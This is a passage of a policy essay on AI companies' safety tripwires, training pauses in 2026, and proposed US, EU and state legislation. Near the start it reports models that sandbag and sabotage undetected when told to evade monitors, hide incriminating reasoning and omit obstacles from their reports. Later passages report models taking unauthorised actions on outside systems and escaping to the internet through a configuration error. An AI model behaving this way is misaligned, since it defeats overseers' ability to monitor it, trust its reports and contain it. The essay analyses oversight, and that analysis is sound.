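Not all the safeguards were ready on 7 August, so OpenAI paused work. By 1 September it considered them sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyber attacks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, including classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

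The results on misalignment were mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

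Those abilities matter because, for a High or Critical model that can undermine its safeguards, the framework's listed response is to require a safety argument that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI argues that Astra rarely tries to misbehave and that monitoring its reasoning is only one layer of protection. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the case for release depend more on tests of Astra's behaviour, which are less convincing for a model that can control what it reveals.

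OpenAI delayed some training, the large RL run and the release of Astra. It hadn't published a release date, so outsiders can't measure the delay exactly. But Astra came out 27 days after the 7 August announcement, so the finding can't have set the release back by much more than that.

Later releases at the Critical level have been more routine. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, followed on 17 November. The framework permits such releases once the safeguards are sufficient, but some of the evidence for the safeguards weakened with the new Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model was better at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI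 also found that resistance to jailbreaks had slipped, and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model meets this threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with what they had in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. thezvi credits the company with admitting this openly. The admission committed OpenAI to little, because High in this category requires only stronger security. OpenAI described the model as the first *externally* released one at this level, which left open whether an internal model had got there earlier.

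### Pauses that no tripwire required

Developers also held back training and releases in 2026 for reasons other than reaching a tripwire. A pause was triggered by a tripwire if an outsider could have predicted it from only the company's published policy and the results of its capability tests. It was discretionary if predicting it also required knowing about an accident or how worried the chief executive was.

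Many of the discretionary pauses came after AI models in training or testing at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on outside computer systems.

OpenAI's 7 August pause on Astra work passes the outsider's test, at least in part, but its two-week pause in RL training probably doesn't. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach. But it described the two-week pause as already over, so that pause must have begun by about 4 August, before the Astra announcement. In September OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident alone. The longer hold on the largest run seems to have had both causes, since that run was meant for future versions of Astra.

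OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on about 20 September, after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. No capability threshold was involved. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

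OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses and now trains these models without internet access, a restriction it intends to keep until it has adequate safeguards. It described the restart in a post on 23 October, three weeks later. A commitment that requires public notice of a pause should also require notice of its end, preferably before training restarts.

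In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at explaining to users what work it had done. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment at the Critical level, so this decision was closer to the written policy than the September training pause. But OpenAI had published no minimum score for staying within scope, so an outsider couldn't have predicted the cancellation.

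The missing standard became more important seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said this model was more likely than the original Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Since poor communication was one reason for cancelling GPT-6.1, the company must have thought the new model's failings were milder or outweighed by other improvements. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that judgment without a published threshold.

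After its own incidents, Anthropic had paused some training by early September, and it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its normal job. This gave the interruption a clearer ending than most of the others had, though Anthropic still decided whether a team had met the criteria.

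Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei says no incident prompted it, according to Diario TI. Anthropic used part of the time to improve security. It reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems, and it built tightly restricted computing clusters to make the model's weights harder to steal.

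According to Zinner, Anthropic had told investors that month that it had reached one of its tripwires, the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic didn't give this as the reason for the delay, and its policy probably didn't require one because its rivals were so close behind. Amodei presents the delay as an experiment, not a lasting commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that developers should "slow down enough to navigate it safely."

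These pauses complicate a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, quoted by Gallagher, that companies would easily discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". In February 2026 Anthropic did drop its general promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed its next model anyway. OpenAI interrupted training twice within a few months, even though it said this greatly hurt its research.

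It may still have limited their length. The training pauses with known dates lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, and none of them tested whether a company would wait a year for a safeguard that nobody yet knew how to build. They also came during unusual public pressure. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. A company that pauses because of public alarm may not pause once the alarm has faded.

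One clear advantage of discretionary pauses is that they can address dangers nobody listed in advance. OpenAI's framework had no rule for a training run that gained access to the internet, but it would have been absurd to continue the run just because no rule covered it. A good commitment could cover such cases with a tripwire based on events. For example, if a model escaped its containment, training would stop until someone outside the research team confirmed that the developer had closed the escape route.

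OpenAI has since proposed a return to thresholds fixed in advance, this time shared between companies. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. As the first safeguard, developers would have to show that people can monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's recent models have become harder to monitor, so its own rule might soon require it to wait.

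The table gives the answers for the four tripwire cases, followed by the pauses and delays that were wholly or mainly discretionary.

| Case | What the policy required | Who decided | Were the safeguards ready? | What the company delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic couldn't rule the capability out | Anthropic | Yes, under a recently narrowed security standard | Nothing announced |
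| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High safeguards for biology before release | OpenAI, as a precaution | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Nothing announced |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High cyber safeguards, including some against misalignment | OpenAI, as a precaution | Disputed | Nothing announced |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | A halt until OpenAI specified a Critical standard, and sufficient safeguards during development | OpenAI | Not fully on 7 August; yes by 1 September, in OpenAI's judgement | Some Astra work, a large RL run and the release, by weeks |
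| OpenAI's two-week pause, summer 2026 | No clear requirement | OpenAI, mainly after an incident | No | RL training of models intended for deployment |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | No clear requirement | Anthropic, after incidents | No | Some training and new product features |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | No clear requirement | OpenAI, after an incident | No | Frontier training, for 11 days |
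| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Misalignment safeguards, but no published minimum for staying within scope | OpenAI, on judgement | No | The release, which it cancelled |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026–January 2027 | Probably nothing | Anthropic, on judgement | Work continuing | Pretraining, by at least six weeks |

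## Turning company commitments into law

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026 and when to start again. Karnofsky had hoped that by about then governments would be able to take over some of these decisions. His Carnegie Endowment paper of September 2024 gives an example schedule with four stages:

1. Over the next one to two years, more institutions publish voluntary commitments. These include governments and civil society groups as well as companies, and AI safety institutes advise on where the tripwires should be.
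2. Meanwhile, companies that already have commitments carry them out and learn which tests and safeguards are practical.
3. Starting in one to two years, attention moves to formal industry standards (ISO standards, for example) and outside audits.
4. From about two years on, policymakers can write regulations based on the commitments that have proved practical.

Most of this has at least begun, though in a different order. California passed a law about a year after the paper appeared, when outside auditing had barely started. Its legislators had few proven commitments to copy and mostly required disclosure. METR's evaluators got employee-like access to Anthropic only in October 2026, and Anthropic gave it voluntarily. In the second stage, after two years of working under its policy, Anthropic concluded that the most demanding parts weren't practical, which left policymakers with less to build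 on than Karnofsky had expected.

### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies had already signed commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, to explain how it had chosen those thresholds, and to take advice from its home government and others. The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below their thresholds.

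That last promise commits a company to pause even if its rivals are going ahead. But the threshold is a level of risk, which nobody can measure reliably, and each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has stayed below it. A company can therefore go ahead with almost any model if it estimates that the remaining risk is low enough.

METR had counted twelve frameworks by December 2025. Two came from companies outside the original sixteen, Magic and Nvidia, so six of the sixteen had published nothing that METR counted. The first stage of Karnofsky's schedule went fairly well by number of documents, but only seven of them had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting, and by that measure it went much less well.

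Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows how little the Seoul text constrains a company. The new policy lets competitors' behaviour justify going ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, since that has no exception for competitors. Anthropic could argue that its own models add little to the total risk. The companies and governments in Seoul gave nobody the authority to settle this question.

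### Three ways to enforce a commitment

An essay in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, distinguishes three ways to enforce if-then commitments. Companies can keep them voluntarily. A government can require each company to write commitments and keep them, without dictating their content, or it can write the commitments itself.

The essay favours legally requiring companies to keep their own commitments. Companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces, but it seemed too early to write specific tripwires into law when so little was known about how to test for them. But if legislators start work only after a model has crossed a tripwire, and then need another 24 months, they may be too late. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute was growing 35-fold a year. At that rate, the leading models would by then have about 1,200 times as much effective compute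 as the model that crossed the tripwire.

The essay's example of the middle course was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The laws passed since then mostly follow the same course but impose lighter duties.

### What the laws require

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. Models usually come under these duties by crossing the 10^25 compute threshold, so the duties apply whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability.

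The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes much closer to an if-then commitment. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Each company still sets its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. These powers apply to the European market, so a developer elsewhere could presumably keep training a model and using it internally after the Commission had acted.

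California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain in it how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what they do when a model reaches one, and how they protect model weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

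New York's legislature tried to go further with the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the three state laws as transparency legislation, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported all three.

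| Measure | Who sets the "if" | Who sets the "then" | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Developer, with advice from governments | Developer | Developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU law sets the compute threshold; developer sets the risk tiers | Developer, under general duties in the Act | Developer; the Commission, within the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer; the state can seek fines |
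| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Developer; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois, SB 315, as Amodei describes it | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The duty to follow a published framework is useful when people disagree about what the framework means. OpenAI and its critics, for example, disagreed about whether a condition in one column of the Preparedness Framework also applied to the next column. If the law obliged OpenAI to comply with that document, an attorney general could ask a court to decide what it means, and OpenAI's own interpretation would not be final.

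A law that holds companies to their own promises penalises them for being specific, because a promise to pause at a 10 percent success rate is much easier to break than a promise to "take appropriate measures". Companies can also write a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI did in May 2026, and keep their more demanding promises elsewhere. They can also change their promises. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change and explain it, but Anthropic was still able to drop its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

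The fines are small next to the cost of compliance. With the invented figure used earlier, a pause would cost a developer $5 billion, which is 5,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost of breaking the law, so a company wouldn't necessarily choose to pay the fine instead of pausing. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, which is less than the pause would cost but enough to worry its directors.

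### Stopping a model without a tripwire

Congress has passed no comparable law, but the US government has already restricted access to AI models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

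So federal officials had not published the conditions for a suspension. Neither company could have looked up which capability would lead to one or which safeguards would end it, and nobody outside the negotiations could check whether officials had treated the two companies alike. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules. An if-then law could leave the government with much the same power but require it to announce in advance when it would use that power.

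Ramzanali and Lenhart call such improvised use of old laws "regulatory debt", by analogy with technical debt, the hasty fixes that programmers later have to redo. They want Congress to create an expert agency that covers competition and personal data as well as AI safety. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on FINRA, through which American securities brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. This arrangement would resemble the standards and audits in Karnofsky's third stage.

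### Have conditional rules made any progress?

Oliver Habryka thinks the AI safety movement backed the wrong kind of regulation. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's new policy, Habryka argues that politicians have been much less interested in conditional rules than in rules that act on AI development directly, such as liability for harm, licensing, and moratoriums on data centres. In early 2026 he had seen no progress on if-then commitments in state or federal law, and he thought nobody had worked out how to connect a capability test to policymaking. He counts the EU's AI Act as direct regulation because it imposes duties on every frontier developer as soon as it takes effect.

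Karnofsky replied that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice contain significant elements of the conditional approach, while attempts to slow AI development had made no progress. He had seen laws that use compute to decide who must report, but almost no support for limiting the size of training runs.

Habryka and Karnofsky disagree partly because they define a conditional rule differently. Habryka is right if the law itself must name a capability and the safeguards it requires. None of the state laws does this, though New York came closest before Hochul's amendments. Karnofsky is right under his broader definition, which includes laws that make companies keep their own conditional promises, but such laws are only as strong as the promises companies choose to write.

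Direct regulation hasn't done well either. SB 1047 would have made developers more liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The suspension in June is the clearest case of an American government holding back a frontier model, but it was neither a conditional rule nor a victory for campaigners who wanted a slowdown.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had defended the early policies, conceded in the same discussion that they depended heavily on becoming regulation, and that this was "now extremely unlikely to happen". By December, that forecast looks somewhat too pessimistic. The heads of the two leading developers have since proposed that models should have to meet safety requirements before passing capability thresholds, though Congress has not enacted these proposals.

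### Amodei's June proposal

Amodei's explanation for Anthropic's earlier caution about legislation resembles Karnofsky's schedule. He writes in his June essay that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so legislation might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first, expecting legislators to learn from the evidence which risks to target. By June he thought there was enough evidence, chiefly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a frontier model's hacking abilities could do.

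Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The outsiders could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

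Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with one based on capabilities, since training dangerous models will probably take less and less compute.

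In June, the trigger for testing was still mainly compute, and officials would decide after the tests whether the risk was acceptable. This is closer to licensing than to an if-then rule, because a developer wouldn't know beforehand which results would get its model blocked.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five principles:

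- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess a frontier model when it starts to train it and when it starts to use it internally, as well as before release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, as Anthropic has already done.
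- **A waiting period.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with them. It could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without meeting the standards.

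The pacing principle would move Karnofsky's whole framework into government. An agency would decide which capabilities require which safeguards, and it could order a pause. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the federal government's AI testing body, for the job. He prefers this system to a cap on computing power but doesn't propose specific thresholds.

Under the pacing principle, regulators need to establish only that a model has passed the threshold and lacks the required safeguards. To use their separate power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, they must judge how dangerous a particular model is. Take the hypothetical model that raises each weapons group's chance of success from 0.1 to 10 percent. An official applying a 5 percent threshold would need only the success rate, while one who had to prove unacceptable risk would need to estimate how many groups there are and how much damage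 each attack would do. The agency would use those harder estimates to choose the threshold, but it could do this once, in public, before any company had a finished model to defend.

The waiting period works in another way, by slowing development more as research gets faster. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each generation of models takes 300 days of research, which can't begin until the previous generation is available to help. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 390 days and cuts the pace from about 1.2 generations a year to 0.9. If automation shortens the research to 30 days, the same wait cuts the pace from about twelve generations a year to three.

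The wait would slow progress less in practice, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that the waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", as Common Dreams reports. The same figures support his objection, since a developer could go from 0.9 generations a year to three, more than a threefold acceleration, while obeying the law. The agency would have to lengthen the wait as research got faster. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would allow about eight generations a year.

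Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum, so that states can pass stricter rules in most areas. He would keep companies liable under existing law if they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees on both points. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient by itself, because companies' incentives differ from the public's. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no added reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

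Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own plan for capability thresholds shared between companies. *People must remain in control of the future* complains that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable rules, and says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared standards would reduce that disadvantage. But Diario TI points out that the plan gives government no specific role, which leaves unclear who would stop a company that ignored the standards.

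### Two other bills

The legislation Anthropic has promoted looks quite different from Amodei's essay. A draft bill that circulated in October 2026 would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Common Dreams calls it an industry draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted, while Diario TI calls it Anthropic's own.

Requiring harm to be "imminent" would remove most of the value of a tripwire. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is dangerous because somebody may eventually ask it to. When the developer releases the model, there may be no plot or attacker yet, so an official would struggle to show that harm was imminent. By the time there was evidence of a plot, the attacker might already have the model's advice. If-then commitments are meant to put safeguards in place before an attacker can get that advice.

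Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, praises Amodei's essay but thinks people should judge Anthropic by its actions. By his account, the only federal bill the company had supported contained none of the sensible measures in the essay. He says the line within Anthropic seems to be that the bill was a mistake, which he doesn't find plausible. He suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

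That is a fair test, because Amodei has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities, and it should be fairly clear who was right by the end of the next congressional session. Bullock's account of Anthropic's record leaves out the three state laws that Amodei says the company helped to pass. But those laws let Anthropic write its own thresholds, and supporting them was a much smaller concession than supporting an agency that could block its models would be.

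Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal regulation. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared a mere slowdown to easing off the accelerator in a car heading for a cliff.

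The temporary pause reverses the if-then approach, since development would stop first and resume once rules existed. The permanent ban does have a tripwire, but no safeguards would make a model that crossed it legal. That avoids arguments about whether safeguards are adequate, but the ban would still need a test for whether a model had crossed it. Models already surpass most people at some intellectual tasks and fall short at others, so somebody would have to decide which tasks count and at how many of them a model must surpass people before it becomes illegal.

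| Proposal | Who sets the "if" | Who sets the "then" | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The law, mainly by compute at first | The law: testing, reporting and security | Government, if the risk is unacceptable |
| Draft bill, October 2026 | The law: imminent catastrophic harm | Government | Government, in that case only |
| Amodei's pacing principle, November 2026 | A qualified agency | The same agency | The same agency |
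| OpenAI's plan, November 2026 | Shared standards | Shared standards | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The law: surpassing human intellectual capabilities | The law: a permanent ban | Government |

### Whether regulators can judge a model

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

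Even a good regulator would make mistakes. If officials reviewed 20 dangerous models and had a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 64 percent, assuming the mistakes were independent. Without a regulator, all 20 might go ahead, so the system would still prevent a lot of harm. But official approval could also cause harm if it led customers, investors or other governments to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken.

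How much this objection matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the agency must show that a model has passed a threshold, companies can proceed when the evidence is inconclusive, and Westover and Sheffield can fairly call the result a stamp of approval. If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are adequate, the model must wait until the evidence is clear. Tests for biological weapons capabilities have become so inconclusive that many models might wait a long time, and the law would then work much like the pause that Amodei rejects. A bill has to assign the burden of proof, and that choice may matter more than the thresholds.

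Other researchers at the same organisation see a role for domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes tentative proposals for controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such control. Because these rules would apply to every model above the specified level, they rely less on finding the flaws in a particular model, but they still require someone to measure capability.

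### Capture and competition

Many opponents distrust whoever would hold these powers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules.

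Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, adds that the organisations qualified to audit frontier models have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Much of the piece is personal abuse, and it overstates by treating all outside evaluators as Anthropic's associates. But few organisations can do this work, and many of their staff come from the same small community. An agency could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, and by barring anyone with a financial interest in a developer.

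Hot Air also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations, while current frontier models use around 10^27. A threshold at 1 percent of the frontier could cover many smaller companies. Anthropic's June framework mostly avoids this problem by covering only companies that also have high revenue or research spending. The critic has a good point if the sample bill leaves that condition out.

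President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Hot Air argues that the law would bind only American companies, and cites a ranking that puts a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

This is the competition argument applied to countries instead of companies, and its strength depends on how much the rules would slow developers. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the rules slowed American developers by three months a year and didn't slow Chinese developers at all, a six-month lead would last two years and a twelve-month lead would last four. Amodei would try to lengthen the American lead by blocking exports of chips and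 chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and making models harder to steal or copy.

Lifland and colleagues argue that domestic rules would also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. If Chinese developers lost half as much time as American ones, the American lead would last twice as long as it would if only American developers slowed down. The argument weakens as the gap closes, since a company that has nearly caught up has less to gain from copying. If the ranking that Hot Air cites is a fair measure, Chinese companies have already nearly caught up, and American companies may have little lead left to give up.

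A treaty could remove the disadvantage by binding both countries. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in 2025. Developers training a model above a compute threshold would undergo audits of the model and of their security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Amodei's June proposal would also use compute to select which developers to examine and a judgement about risk to decide which to stop.

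There is a little common ground for such a treaty. Hot Air reports that China's AI safety framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, although a Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Inspection would be harder to agree on. Hot Air predicts that no Chinese company would let Western auditors into its laboratories, and American companies would probably be just as reluctant to admit Chinese auditors.
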